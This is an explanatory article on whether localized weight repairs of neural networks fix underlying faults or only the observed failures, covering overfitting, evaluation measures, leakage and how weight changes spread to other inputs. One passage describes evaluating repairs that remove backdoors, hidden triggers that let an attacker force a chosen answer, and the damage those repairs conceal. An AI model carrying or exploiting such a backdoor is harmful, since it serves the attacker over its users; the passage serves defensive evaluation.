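# Whether repairing a few weights of a neural network fixes a fault or only the observed failures

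## What a localized weight repair is and how it can fail

Localized weight repair corrects a trained neural network by changing only a small, selected set of its weights. Engineers use it when a network that generally works well gives wrong answers on some known inputs. Researchers have tried it on image classifiers, aircraft controllers and language models, and it often corrects the known wrong answers. It is harder to determine whether it also removes the weakness that produced them.

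### Networks and counterexamples

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers *v* from the layer before it, forms weighted sums of them and applies a fixed non-linear function σ to each sum. Its output is σ(*Wv*), where *W* is the table of the layer's weights. A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The individual weights are set by a training algorithm, not by a person. The algorithm runs through many examples with known answers and repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the error.

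The numbers in the middle layers are the network's hidden features. Some correspond to something we could name, such as an edge or a patch of fur, but many do not. The last layer combines these features into one score, called a logit, for each possible answer. A classifier gives the answer with the highest logit. The possible answers are the turns a collision-avoidance network can advise, or the words or word fragments that could come next in a language model's text.

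A counterexample is an input on which the network gives a wrong or forbidden output. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) describes one for SqueezeNet, an 18-layer image classifier with 727,626 weights and other adjustable numbers. The network labels a picture of a fox squirrel as a sea lion with 99% confidence. Classifiers usually compute confidences from the logits so that the ratio of two confidences is *e* raised to the difference of their logits. The sea lion's logit must therefore be at least about 4.6 higher than the squirrel's, and a repair of this picture has to close that gap. The repair doesn't have to correct any other error, although the network makes many. Its accuracy was 93.6% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, but only 18% on a collection of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

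### Retraining, fine-tuning and localized repair

The most obvious response to a counterexample is to add the failing inputs to the original training data and retrain the network. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that this takes days or weeks even for a network as small as SqueezeNet, and that the original data may be private, deleted or lost. They add that retraining can change every weight, so it can introduce new errors while removing the old ones.

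Fine-tuning takes less computation than retraining because it continues from the existing weights, on a smaller set of examples collected after the failures were found. It does not need the old data, but without that data nothing preserves the old behaviour, and the network may lose some of what it learned before. Sotoudeh and Thakur call this loss drawdown. Both methods also depend heavily on settings such as step size, and a failed attempt does not prove that other settings would fail too.

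Localized weight repair changes only a few of a network's weights, so that most of its behaviour might survive. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) sorts repair methods by how much of the network they address. It points out that each family rests on its own assumption about where errors come from, so a localized repair already involves a guess about the cause. Methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole model assume that the data were at fault. Layer-level methods assume that one layer learned badly or that the structure is poor, and methods that work on single neurons, the units that compute the weighted sums, assume that a few badly trained neurons are responsible.

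Most localized repairs have two steps. The first, fault localization, ranks weights or neurons by how responsible they seem to be for the failure. It uses a repair set, which contains failing inputs and some that the network handles correctly, to find weights that matter a great deal to the failing inputs and little to the correct ones. One measure is how fast the error on the failing inputs would change if a given weight moved slightly. NeuRecover instead searches the training history for weights that have changed significantly over time, according to the survey in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025). More recently, *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) approximates a rule from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result among its contributors, and applies it to the network's units.

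The second step finds new values for the selected weights. Some methods search by trial and error, scoring each candidate patch by how many failures it corrects and how many correct outputs it preserves. Others train the selected weights as usual but freeze the rest. Still others write the desired outputs as mathematical constraints and use a solver to find weights that satisfy them. The number of weights a repair may change is its weight budget, which can be tiny. *Arachne* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019), a search-based method tested mainly on image classifiers, mostly selects fewer than 30 weights.

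### What happened in program repair

This two-step procedure and the main worry about it both come from software engineering. Automated program repair tools take a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. They locate suspicious lines, try changes and stop when the program passes every test. For years, researchers often judged the patches by the same tests that had guided the repair.

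Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, distinguished repairing a fault from repairing only the observed failures. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small C programs that students had submitted as homework, each with two independently written sets of tests. One set guided the repair, and the other stayed hidden until the patch was finished. Two repair tools made 62,240 attempts each. GenProg found a patch for 59.9% of the programs it tried, and TrpAutoRepair for 57.1%. Every patch passed all the tests that had guided it, but the median patch from either tool passed 75% of the hidden tests. The mean was 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for TrpAutoRepair. Patches that pass the given tests but fail others are said to overfit, a term already used in machine learning for models that do well only on their training data.

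In one of their cases, a student's function was supposed to return the median of three numbers. It failed when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second, and returned nothing sensible for (2, 0, 1). GenProg produced a patch containing the rule "if the second number is smaller than the first, return the third". The patched function passed all six tests in the guiding set, because only (2, 0, 1) among them had a second number smaller than the first. On the other set, it now got (8, 2, 6) right, but it returned 8 for (6, 2, 8) and 2 for (8, 6, 2), both of which the student's original had answered correctly.

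Two further findings bear on weight repair. Programs that already passed most of their tests were more likely to get worse under repair than better, and a trained network worth repairing usually passes most of its tests too. Small patches were no safer. GenProg normally trims each patch to a minimal version, and switching the trimming off made no detectable difference to the overfitting. TrpAutoRepair never makes more than one edit, and its median patch still failed a quarter of the hidden tests. A guiding set that covered more of the program's behaviour did help. The programs were beginners' exercises of a couple of dozen lines, so the percentages themselves may not apply to large software, let alone to networks.

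Newer repair tools have the same problem. In *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with language models that write patches for real Python projects. Of the 229 Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed a generated test, 50 (21.8%) failed the projects' hidden tests. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33.0%) did. Both models are now old, but on average their repairs did more good than harm, which was an improvement on 2015. However, letting the models revise their patches against the generated test raised these overfitting rates to 25.5% and 35.9%. *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) gives a reason to expect that overfitting can't be eliminated. Tests specify only part of what a program should do, so passing them can never prove that a patch is correct.

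### Three ways a weight patch can fail

Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, divide a program's inputs into those it handles wrongly and those it handles correctly. A perfect patch corrects all of the first group and breaks none of the second. Other patches can fall short through incomplete fixing, where the program still handles some of the first group wrongly, or by introducing regressions, where it now handles some of the second group wrongly. The two failures are independent. In one of their examples, a function should add 1 to whole numbers from 1 to 7 and subtract 1 from all others, but it stops adding at 4. Given tests at 0, 1, 7 and 10, a repair tool may move the limit to 9, which corrects every faulty input but breaks 8 and 9.

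In a neural network, the repair set serves the same purpose as the guiding tests, and the repair can fail in the same two ways. Suppose a driving system misreads some stop signs as 60 km/h speed limits, and an engineer patches the network using fifty photographs of such signs. Sohn and colleagues give this misreading as an example of an error worth a targeted repair.

The patch may not fix held-out failures of the same kind, which are photographs of other stop signs that the network also misclassified as speed limits but that the repair method was not given. If the network still misclassifies them, the patch has fixed only the fifty pictures used for the repair and not the underlying weakness.

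The repair may also fail on slight variations of the inputs it fixed, such as one of the fifty photographs made a little darker or shifted by a few pixels. In the terms of Yu and colleagues, this is often incomplete fixing, but it deserves separate treatment for networks because their inputs can vary continuously. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe a classifier of handwritten digits whose accuracy drops from 96.5% to 20% when fog covers the images. A continuous line of images with more or less fog connects a clear image to its foggy version, and no list of examples can include them all. Some methods therefore attempt a region repair, which guarantees the correct output on a whole set of inputs and not only on listed points.

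Finally, the patch may break correct behaviour elsewhere. The model may start to read real speed-limit signs as stop signs, or to misread unrelated signs. You et al. add that such damage can be worse than its share of the errors suggests, because people adapt to how a system behaves. A doctor who has learned where a diagnostic model is reliable will go on trusting it there after an update has made it wrong.

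Sotoudeh and Thakur restate these failures as requirements. A repaired network should be correct on the failing inputs used to repair it, correct on similar inputs, and unchanged on dissimilar ones. Only the first requirement can be checked on the repair set. Checking the other two requires inputs that were not used in the repair, but You et al. found that some earlier evaluations had used part of the test data for the repair.

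### What counts as a fault

When a program returns the wrong median, a programmer has written a wrong line. The analogy with networks weakens here because, as *DeepLocalize* (2021) and *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) both note, a misclassification need not mean that the network contains a bug. No trained network is guaranteed to be right every time. A classifier released with a known accuracy of 93.6% will get about 640 of every 10,000 comparable images wrong. Some faults in networks are mistakes in the ordinary sense, such as an unsuitable type of layer, and are in the source code that builds the model. Weight repair targets errors that arise from training. Sohn and colleagues say they use the word "fault" for convenience and do not mean to settle what a fault in a network is.

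A *localized fault* is a failure caused by a small, identifiable set of weights. A *distributed fault* is a failure that many weights cause together and none causes alone.

Localized faults exist, because researchers can create them. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) used strong random noise to overwrite eight neighbouring rows of a single weight table in a language model with 27 billion weights. The damaged model could solve almost none of its test problems, and the researchers knew exactly what had caused the failure. Errors that reflect the training data as a whole are natural candidates for distributed faults. Sohn and colleagues trained a classifier to tell men from women, using a collection of portraits with roughly ten male faces for every three female ones. It reached 98.24% accuracy on men and 86.86% on women. The imbalance was present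 throughout training and could have influenced any of the weights, so there is no particular reason to expect that only a few of them cause the accuracy gap, though it remains possible.

A fault can also have a simple cause that affects many weights, or a cause outside the weights. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, studied faults that arise when someone moves a vision model from one system to another. In one type, the conversion flips the small grids of weights the network uses to scan an image. This single operation may have altered the weights of several layers, but repeating it undoes the damage. In another type, the weights are intact, but the new system feeds the network inverted images, like photographic negatives. Editing the first layer and the normalization step after it can compensate almost perfectly, even though neither was faulty.

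In all these planted cases, the experimenter knows where the fault is. Sohn and colleagues also planted a fault to test whether their localization step finds the right weight. They deliberately changed a single weight and looked for it, because nobody knew the location of the faults behind the errors that remained after training.

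## Measuring whether a repair generalizes

To tell whether a repair fixes the fault or only the observed failures, an evaluator has to withhold some failures of the same kind from the repair method and count how many the patched network gets right. The evaluator also has to count how many previously correct answers the patch makes wrong, and check whether a cruder change would have done as well.

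### Keeping test data out of the repair

A sound evaluation needs four separate sets of inputs. The training set produces the original network, the repair set guides the patch, and the validation set helps the evaluator choose among candidate patches and settings. The evaluator uses the test set only after the patch is final. For a classifier of handwritten digits, You and colleagues used 54,000 images for training, 6,000 for validation, 5,000 for repair and 5,000 for testing. They ran each repair three times because many methods involve randomness.

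Training data rarely make a good repair set, because networks make few errors on them. Sohn and colleagues trained a traffic-sign classifier that got 99.99% of 39,209 training images right, leaving about four failures, and 97.41% of 12,630 test images right, leaving about 327. They used half of the test images for repair and the other half for evaluation. In *REPTRAN*, Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) repaired transformer image classifiers, and set aside a fifth of the training images for repair before training. Either approach works as long as each image is used for only one of training, repair or evaluation.

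The evaluations that You and colleagues criticize for breaking this rule include those of the methods FSGMix and *DeepRepair* (2020). These evaluations took repair data from the validation or test set, or used the test set as the validation set. Suppose a test set holds 100 targeted failures and researchers use 50 of them for the repair. The patch corrects 45 of these but only 10 of the other 50. Its repair rate is 55% on all 100 failures but 20% on the 50 held out.

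Choosing the best of several patches on test data also inflates results, even if the repair itself never used those data. Suppose a kind of failure has eight held-out examples, and each of 20 patches has an independent 50% chance of correcting each example. The chance that at least one patch corrects seven or eight is about 51%. A researcher who reports that patch's result will claim a repair rate of at least 87.5% when the true rate is 50%.

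The 18 kinds of failure that Ishimoto and colleagues targeted had only 8 to 42 examples each in the test set. If a patch corrects six of eight, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true repair rate runs from about 41% to 93%. Ishimoto and colleagues averaged five runs of each repair, which reduces the effect of randomness in the search but doesn't increase the number of failures tested.

Leakage can also make damage look smaller. In one experiment, Sohn and colleagues drew the repair inputs from the entire test set and then counted how many inputs in that same set the repair broke. The search had rewarded candidates for preserving those inputs, so the damage on new inputs may have been greater.

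Work on language models follows the same principle under other names. *Neuron Patching* (2023) repairs code-writing models with a small "patch set" and then tests them on two "probe sets" that don't overlap with it. One measures generalization, and the other measures specificity, which is whether unrelated behaviour stays the same.

### The basic measures

A hypothetical network classifies 9,000 of 10,000 test inputs correctly. Of its 1,000 errors, 100 are of the kind an engineer wants to remove, and a separate repair set contains 50 more of that kind. The patch corrects 48 of the 50 errors in the repair set and 80 of the 100 in the test set. It also causes the network to misclassify 1% of the test inputs it previously classified correctly, and leaves the other 900 errors unchanged.

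| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repair rate, seen failures | corrected ÷ all targeted failures in the repair set | 48 ÷ 50 = 96% |
| Repair rate, held-out failures | corrected ÷ all targeted failures in the test set | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% |
| Generalization ratio | held-out repair rate ÷ seen repair rate | 0.80 ÷ 0.96 = 0.83 |
| Break rate | newly wrong ÷ previously correct test inputs | 90 ÷ 9,000 = 1% |
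| Negative flip rate | newly wrong ÷ all test inputs | 90 ÷ 10,000 = 0.9% |
| Accuracy change | (newly right − newly wrong) ÷ all test inputs | (80 − 90) ÷ 10,000 = −0.1 points |

With 100 targeted failures and 9,000 correct inputs, a patch that repairs 80% of the failures and breaks 1% of the correct inputs leaves the network with ten fewer correct answers than before. The patch avoids a net loss only if it breaks no more than 0.89% of the correct inputs, and this limit is lower for rarer failures. One of the classifiers in *REPTRAN* got 9,118 of 10,000 test images right, and two of the kinds of error targeted for repair had only eight test failures each. Repairing all eight failures of one kind would produce a net loss if the patch broke more than 0.09% of the correct images. An engineer may still accept a net loss if the targeted error is much more dangerous than the new ones.

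Sohn and colleagues measure generalization by dividing the repair rate on held-out failures by the rate on seen failures. When a small classifier mistook cats for dogs, their patches corrected 83% of the seen failures and 71% of the held-out ones, a ratio of 0.86. The ratio alone can mislead, because a patch that corrects only 5% of each group still has a ratio of 1. It is also undefined when a patch corrects no seen failures. When there are few failures, one image can change the ratio substantially. For one traffic-sign error, the patches corrected about 3 of 16 seen failures and 4 of 16 held-out ones, and that difference of one image produced a ratio of 1.33. Over the ten most frequent traffic-sign errors, the mean ratio was 1.37 with a standard deviation of 1.63. Readers therefore need both repair rates and the number of failures used to calculate them.

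The negative flip rate comes from *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which deals with model updates in general. It equals the break rate multiplied by the old accuracy, so the two are close when the old network is accurate and differ more as its accuracy falls. You et al. define backward compatibility as the chance that a previously correct input becomes wrong, which is the break rate, but they measure it with the negative flip rate. For their least accurate classifier (65.54%), a negative flip rate of 1% means a break rate of 1.53%.

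A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions and computes one linear function in each. For region repairs, *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) reports the share of previously correct regions outside the patched area that become incorrect.

### Checking the denominators

Published repair rates do not always match the formulas given for them. You et al. give a formula that divides the number of corrected inputs by the number of all test inputs. Their digit classifier was already right on 97.90% of the test inputs, so no repair could score above 2.1% under that formula. Yet they report over 70% for Apricot, a method that moves a network's weights towards those of copies trained on parts of the data.

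The other reported figures fit the rate only if its denominator is the number of failures. The classifier got 105 of 5,000 test images wrong. Apricot raised the number of correct answers by 1.18%, or about 58 images, and its negative flip rate of 0.39% means that just under 20 correct answers became wrong. It must therefore have corrected about 77 images, which is 74% of the failures but only 1.5% of all inputs. These failures are of every kind, so the rate does not measure the repair of one targeted error.

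Sohn and colleagues report a break rate of 0.31% in their text and 3.1% in their table of results for the same experiment. The same bookkeeping shows that the table is right. The classifier originally got 7,249 of 10,000 images right. On average the patches corrected 7.4% of the 2,751 failures, or about 204, yet the number of correct answers fell by 14. The patches must therefore have broken about 218 images, or 3.0% of those the classifier had got right.

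The change in accuracy alone would not have revealed those 218 broken images, because gains on other images nearly cancelled them out. Sotoudeh and Thakur's drawdown for their photograph classifier has the same weakness. It is the accuracy before the repair minus the accuracy after it, measured on images that include some the original network misclassified, so a drawdown of zero could mean that the repair broke as many images as it fixed.

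Damage can also be concentrated in one class. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) examined repairs meant to remove a backdoor, a hidden trigger that lets an attacker force a chosen answer. One repair of a classifier with 100 classes cut the attack's success rate to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points, but the worst-hit class lost between 24 and 26 points of accuracy in each of three repetitions. With 100 equally large classes, a loss of 25 points in one lowers overall accuracy by only 0.25 points, which modest gains in other classes can outweigh.

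Song and colleagues therefore compute a loss for each class *c*:

*D*(*c*) = max(0, accuracy on *c* before the repair − accuracy on *c* after it)

They report the largest loss in any class and the average loss across the worst-hit fifth of the classes. Gains can still offset losses within each class's *D*(*c*), so it supplements the break rate but cannot replace it.

### What counts as the same kind of failure

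A held-out repair rate depends on which failures the evaluator counts as the same kind. Ishimoto and colleagues use three definitions that would fit the earlier example of a driving system that classifies a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit. The narrowest covers all stop signs that the network classifies as 60 km/h limits (a class pair). The second covers everything the network wrongly classifies as a 60 km/h limit (the false positives of a class). The third covers every stop sign that the network classifies as something else (the false negatives of a class).

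Some studies define a fault by something other than class. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired an aircraft collision-avoidance network that violated a safety rule, and tested it on 5,466 counterexamples to the same rule from outside the repair set. *DeepRepair* groups failures by the type of image corruption, with 15 types including snow and motion blur. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) requires the network to give the right answer on every input within a small distance of the original, and it reports generalization separately from defence against new attacks.

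A patch can generalize under one definition and fail under another. It may make the network robust to every slight change in one photograph of a stop sign and do nothing for other stop signs. It may also change the network's answer for misread stop signs from "speed limit 60" to "yield". The network would then mistake fewer stop signs for speed limits, but it would recognize no more stop signs than before. A failure should therefore count as repaired only if the new answer is correct.

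Some sets of failures have no feature in common. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired their photograph classifier on up to 752 difficult photographs, but they could not build a set to test generalization because the photographs shared no feature from which the network should generalize. Their experiment can show whether the repair worked on those photographs and what side effects it had, but not whether it generalized. *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (2022) adds that one set of failures may contain several groups with different causes. A pooled repair rate of 50% could then mean that the repair corrects one group completely and another not at all, so each group needs its own rate.

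The evaluator should settle the definition before seeing which failures the patch corrects. Ishimoto and colleagues chose their target errors by how often each occurred in the repair set, then looked up the matching errors in the test set.

### Controls

A high held-out repair rate does not show that the repair method found the right weights, because other changes might have achieved the same rate. Three controls test for this. Li and colleagues chose their controls before any run so that they could not pick weak ones after seeing the results.

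To test whether fault localization helps, the evaluator picks the same number of weights at random from the same layers and runs the same search on them. If the result is as good, fault localization contributed nothing. The number of weights has to match because a search that can change more weights has more ways to succeed. REPTRAN changes 472 weights, while Arachne selected 11 on average in the same networks, so Ishimoto and colleagues tested random selections of both sizes and built a version of Arachne that can select any number. However, many weights have little effect on the output, so a method can beat random selection by finding influential weights even if they didn't cause the failure. A stricter control would draw at random from weights about as influential as the ones the method selected.

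A patch should be compared with a change to the output bias alone. The last layer computes the logit of each class *k* as *w*(*k*)·*h* + *b*(*k*), where *h* is the hidden features and the bias *b*(*k*) is a constant. Lowering the bias of "60 limit" by *c* changes the answer on every input where that class led the runner-up by less than *c*. This corrects some held-out stop signs without making the network better at recognizing them, and it causes errors on real 60 limit signs where the correct class had a narrow lead. The evaluator should choose *c* so that the bias change and the patch have the same break rate, and then compare their held-out repair rates. If the patch does no better, it may only have made the network answer "60 limit" less often.

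Sometimes a bias change is the right repair. Li and colleagues planted several faults, one of which added 6 to the bias for "background" in an object detector. Two of the three language-model agents assigned to repair it found the fault without any labelled images. In ordinary training, the updates to the biases of such a layer sum to zero for every example, so biases that start near zero should still sum to about zero afterward. Here they summed to 6.03, and the whole excess was in one bias. Removing that excess restored the detector's score.

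If ordinary fine-tuning on the same repair set corrects as many held-out failures as the repair and breaks no more inputs, the benefit came from the data and not from the choice of weights. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared their method with two versions of fine-tuning. One changed all the weights. The other changed a single layer, penalized large changes and held back a quarter of the repair set to decide when to stop. Sohn and colleagues added a version that fine-tunes only the weights their localization step had selected, which separates the effect of choosing the weights from the effect of how they are changed.

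Sotoudeh and Thakur fine-tuned a digit classifier on points sampled from ten lines between clear and foggy images. One step size raised accuracy on unseen foggy digits by 4.2 percentage points, and another raised it by 27.5. Anyone comparing fine-tuning with a repair method should therefore choose the settings of both with equal care, using the validation set.

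## How a change to a few weights reaches other inputs

A repair method calculates a patch from a few inputs, but the network uses the changed weights on every input. In the last layer, where each score is a weighted sum, we can calculate exactly how much a patch for one input changes the score of another. The same calculation is approximate in earlier layers.

### The last layer

A class's score is *w*·*h* + *b*, where the dot product *w*·*h* multiplies each hidden feature by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose a failing input has features *h*₀, and the score of its correct class is too low by *m*. For the fox squirrel that SqueezeNet labels a sea lion, *m* is about 4.6. A repair must change the weights by some *δ* such that *δ*·*h*₀ = *m*.

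Many changes meet this condition. A dot product can never exceed the product of the two lengths, so *δ* must have a length of at least *m*/|*h*₀|. It has exactly that length when it points in the same direction as *h*₀:

*δ* = *m*·*h*₀/|*h*₀|²

Any other input, with features *h*, then gains

*δ*·*h* = *m*·(*h*·*h*₀)/|*h*₀|²

The fraction (*h*·*h*₀)/|*h*₀|² is the overlap between the two inputs. It is 1 for the failing input itself and 0 for an input whose features are orthogonal to *h*₀ (their dot product is zero). The formula does not depend on whether the network was right about the other input, so the gain that helps to correct a failure of the same kind also moves a correctly classified sea lion with the same overlap just as far towards "squirrel". *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) finds the same condition for language models, where an edit to one fact leaves the others untouched only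 if their internal representations are perfectly orthogonal to that fact's.

ReLU outputs are never negative, so the overlap between two inputs' features after a ReLU layer can't be negative either. Raising a class's weights to correct one failure therefore raises that class's score on every input that shares an active feature with the failed input, and lowers it on none. Raising the class's bias also never lowers its score, but it raises the score by the same amount on every input.

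The repair could instead lower the weights of the wrong class, or split the change evenly between the two classes. An even split raises the squirrel's score by only *m*/2, so photographs of other animals are less likely to be misclassified as squirrels. But it also lowers the sea lion's score, so photographs of real sea lions with overlapping features are more likely to be assigned to another class.

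When the repair set contains several failures of one class, the smallest change is a weighted sum of their features, and each failure that overlaps with another input raises that input's score for the class. Accuracy on other inputs can therefore fall quickly as more failures are repaired. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* examined a digit classifier that carried a watermark, a set of random images with assigned labels. An earlier method had computed minimal changes to the output layer that gave those images different labels. Relabelling one image cut the accuracy on ordinary digits from 96.8% to 87.5%, relabelling five cut it to 57.1%, and relabelling 25 cut it to 6.7%, which is worse than guessing among ten digits. The network had presumably learned the watermark firmly, which would make *m* large, so correcting ordinary errors may reduce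 accuracy less.

If a weight budget limits the repair to the weights in a set *S*, then *h*₀*S*, a copy of *h*₀ with every feature outside *S* set to zero, replaces *h*₀ in the calculation. The smallest change becomes *m*·*h*₀*S*/|*h*₀*S*|². Since *h*₀*S* is never longer than *h*₀, this change is never smaller than the full change, and it is usually larger because fewer weights must supply the same gain. Only the selected features count towards the overlap. Inputs that share those features may gain more than they would from the full change, and inputs that share only the others gain nothing.

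### A worked example

Suppose a network has three hidden features, and a failing input with *h*₀ = (2, 1, 0) needs a gain of 1. Since |*h*₀|² = 5, the smallest weight change that produces this gain is (0.4, 0.2, 0). If the repair may change only the first weight, that weight must supply the whole gain, so the change is (0.5, 0, 0). Three other inputs illustrate the effect of each change outside the repair set.

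| Input | Features | Gain that changes the answer | Gain from full change | Gain from one-weight change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure in the repair set | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second failure, held out | (2, 0, 1) | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Third failure, held out | (0, 2, 1) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Correct input | (1.8, 0, 2) | above 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.9 |

Both patches correct the failure they were computed from, so results on the repair set don't distinguish them. The full change also corrects both held-out failures and doesn't break the input the network already handled correctly. The one-weight change breaks that input and corrects only the second failure, because the third failure's first feature is zero.

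Changing fewer weights is not always worse. Suppose a correct input with features (0, 3, 0) flips at a gain above 0.5. The full change would flip it with a gain of 0.6, while the one-weight change would not affect it. A small set of weights works well if other failures share the selected features and correct inputs mostly lack them. Fault localization is meant to find such a set, but it can compare only the inputs in the repair set.

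The result also depends on how the size of a change is measured. The lengths above are Euclidean, and by that measure the full change (0.45) is smaller than the one-weight change (0.5). Sotoudeh and Thakur instead minimize either the sum of the absolute changes or the largest single change. By the sum, the one-weight change is the smallest possible, at 0.5 against 0.6 for the full change. By the largest single change, (⅓, ⅓, 0) is one of the smallest possible changes. It corrects the third failure but gives the second a gain of only 0.67, when it needs 0.7. Each of the three patches is smallest by one of these measures and fixes the whole repair set, but they correct different held-out failures.

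### Earlier layers

A weight in an earlier layer affects the score only through the units that come after it. Suppose the weight connects unit *j* to unit *i*, and a repair raises it by a small amount *ε*. If no unit switches on or off, the score on a given input changes by

*ε* × (output of *j*) × (1 if *i* is on, 0 if it is off) × (effect of *i* on the score)

Changing a weight affects every input that activates the path through that weight, whatever the input shows. In a layer that scans an image with a small grid of weights, the change also applies at every position in the image, because the layer uses the same grid throughout.

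The last factor depends on which later units are on. For example, the patch might raise unit *i*, which feeds two later units, by 0.5 on three inputs. One later unit adds twice what it receives from *i* to the score, and the other subtracts twice what it receives. The score then rises by 1 on an input where only the adding unit is on, stays the same where both are on, and falls by 1 where only the subtracting unit is on. Changing one weight can thus correct the output on the first input, leave the second unchanged and make the third worse, although it raises unit *i* equally on all three.

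For any selection of weights, the gradient *g* lists how fast the score on a given input changes with each weight. It replaces *h* in the last-layer formulas. If *g*₀ is the gradient on the failing input, the smallest change to the weights that corrects that input is about *m*·*g*₀/|*g*₀|², and this changes another input's score by about *m*·(*g*·*g*₀)/|*g*₀|². *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) derives the same dot product for ordinary training steps, with a remainder that grows with the square of the step size.

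Within one fully connected layer, the dot product of two inputs' gradients is the product of two other dot products, one between the features that enter the layer and one between the effects of the layer's units on the score. If the features come from ReLU units, the first cannot be negative, but the second can. When a repair changes several layers at once, the dot product between features matters even for a single input. *A Theoretical Framework for Inference Learning* (2022) points out that changes to earlier layers alter the features that enter a later one. If the new features have a negative dot product with the old ones, the update to the later layer moves its output in the wrong direction.

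In a language model, how a change in a word's score affects its probability depends on how the scores of competing words change. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a decomposition by Ren and Sutherland with three factors. The first is the similarity of gradients, and the second measures the error on the training example. The third converts changes in scores into changes in log probabilities by subtracting the average change over all words, weighted by their probabilities. A patch that raised every score equally would therefore change no probability.

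A repair method may be unable to correct some failures in an earlier layer. *NNrepair* (2021) identifies which units are on and off for correctly classified inputs, and adjusts weights until the failing input produces the same pattern. In one of its small examples, the failing input already has the same pattern as a correct one, so the method has nothing to adjust in that layer and repairs the last layer instead.

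No layer is always the safest to change. When Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired SqueezeNet on 400 difficult photographs, repairing earlier layers could reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs far more than repairing later ones. The opposite happened in their three-layer digit classifier. When they repaired it on 100 lines between clear and foggy digits, changing the last layer reduced accuracy on clear digits by 5.9 percentage points, while changing the layer before it reduced accuracy by 2.4.

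Overlaps in a large model can be small even between inputs that mean the same thing. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) changed facts in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, and measured how much of each change reached the same fact in other languages. They used ROME, which rewrites a fact by changing one weight table in a middle layer. Its formula contains the overlap above, but gives less weight to feature directions that are common in ordinary text. For edits made in English, the overlap was 0.212 with German, 0.086 with Chinese, 0.025 with Hindi and 0.015 with Urdu, so a Hindi question about the edited fact received about a fortieth of the change that the English question did.

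A large overlap would not have been enough, because the other input may need a change in a different direction. The last layer produces only one number per class, but a middle layer produces a long list of numbers. Verma and colleagues compared the change each English edit made with the change an edit in the other language would have made. On average, the part of the second change that was orthogonal to the English change was about 0.9 times as long as the English change.

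They then trained the model to represent the same fact more similarly across languages, which raised the overlap with Hindi from 0.025 to 0.618 and quadrupled the overlap with German, from 0.212 to 0.858. The share of edits that made the new answer more probable than the old one barely changed in Hindi (49.6% to 50.2%) and fell in German (72.6% to 61.2%), though it rose by 12.5 percentage points in Urdu and 5.9 in Chinese. These shares are a rough guide, because before the extra training the edits succeeded in only 50.8% of cases even in English.

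### Few weights or few inputs

A "local" repair can mean one that changes few weights or one that affects few inputs. A repair can be local in the first sense without being local in the second, because even one changed weight can alter a network's output everywhere. For this reason, *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* describes a limit on the number of changed weights as only a structural constraint.

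The effect can be extreme in language models. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports the results of setting between one and six previously identified weights to zero in each of five models. All five lost most of their ability to predict text. In Mistral-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, zeroing one weight cut accuracy on four-choice science questions from 80.3% to 25.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In one of the smaller models, the same nine weight positions produced the largest spikes in activity on all 1,000 text samples, so their influence did not depend on particular inputs. Zeroing the two largest candidate weights in each of five other models had no measurable effect, which shows that size alone does not identify such influential weights.

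Changing the same number of weights can have very different effects. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 top-ranked super weights of a model with 1.3 billion weights, its accuracy fell from 60.7% to 26.3%. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised it to 64.2%. The random control was run only once, but a 38-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

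A model can be designed so that changing a few of its weights affects few inputs. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) replaced one layer of a language model with a memory of a million slots, each holding a list of trainable numbers. The model reads only a tiny fraction of the slots for each word fragment, so in the overlap formula nearly all entries of *h* are zero, and two unrelated inputs share few nonzero entries. But the model uses some slots for almost every input, for example to help with grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore updated only the slots that the model used much more for a new fact than for ordinary text. They also tried updating the same number of slots but choosing those used most for the new fact, regardless of their use in ordinary text. The model then learned the new facts about equally well if the number of slots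 was large enough, but it forgot more of what it had known.

The selective updates lowered scores on a separate set of questions by 11%, compared with 89% for fine-tuning a whole model and 71% for LoRA, which trains a compact addition to entire weight tables. This comparison is less controlled, because the other two methods were applied to a model without the memory and used a different training algorithm. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, repeated the approach on a smaller model. Two measures of forgetting stayed within about a point of the original. Accuracy on medical exam questions rose by 2.5 points, less than with LoRA or full fine-tuning.

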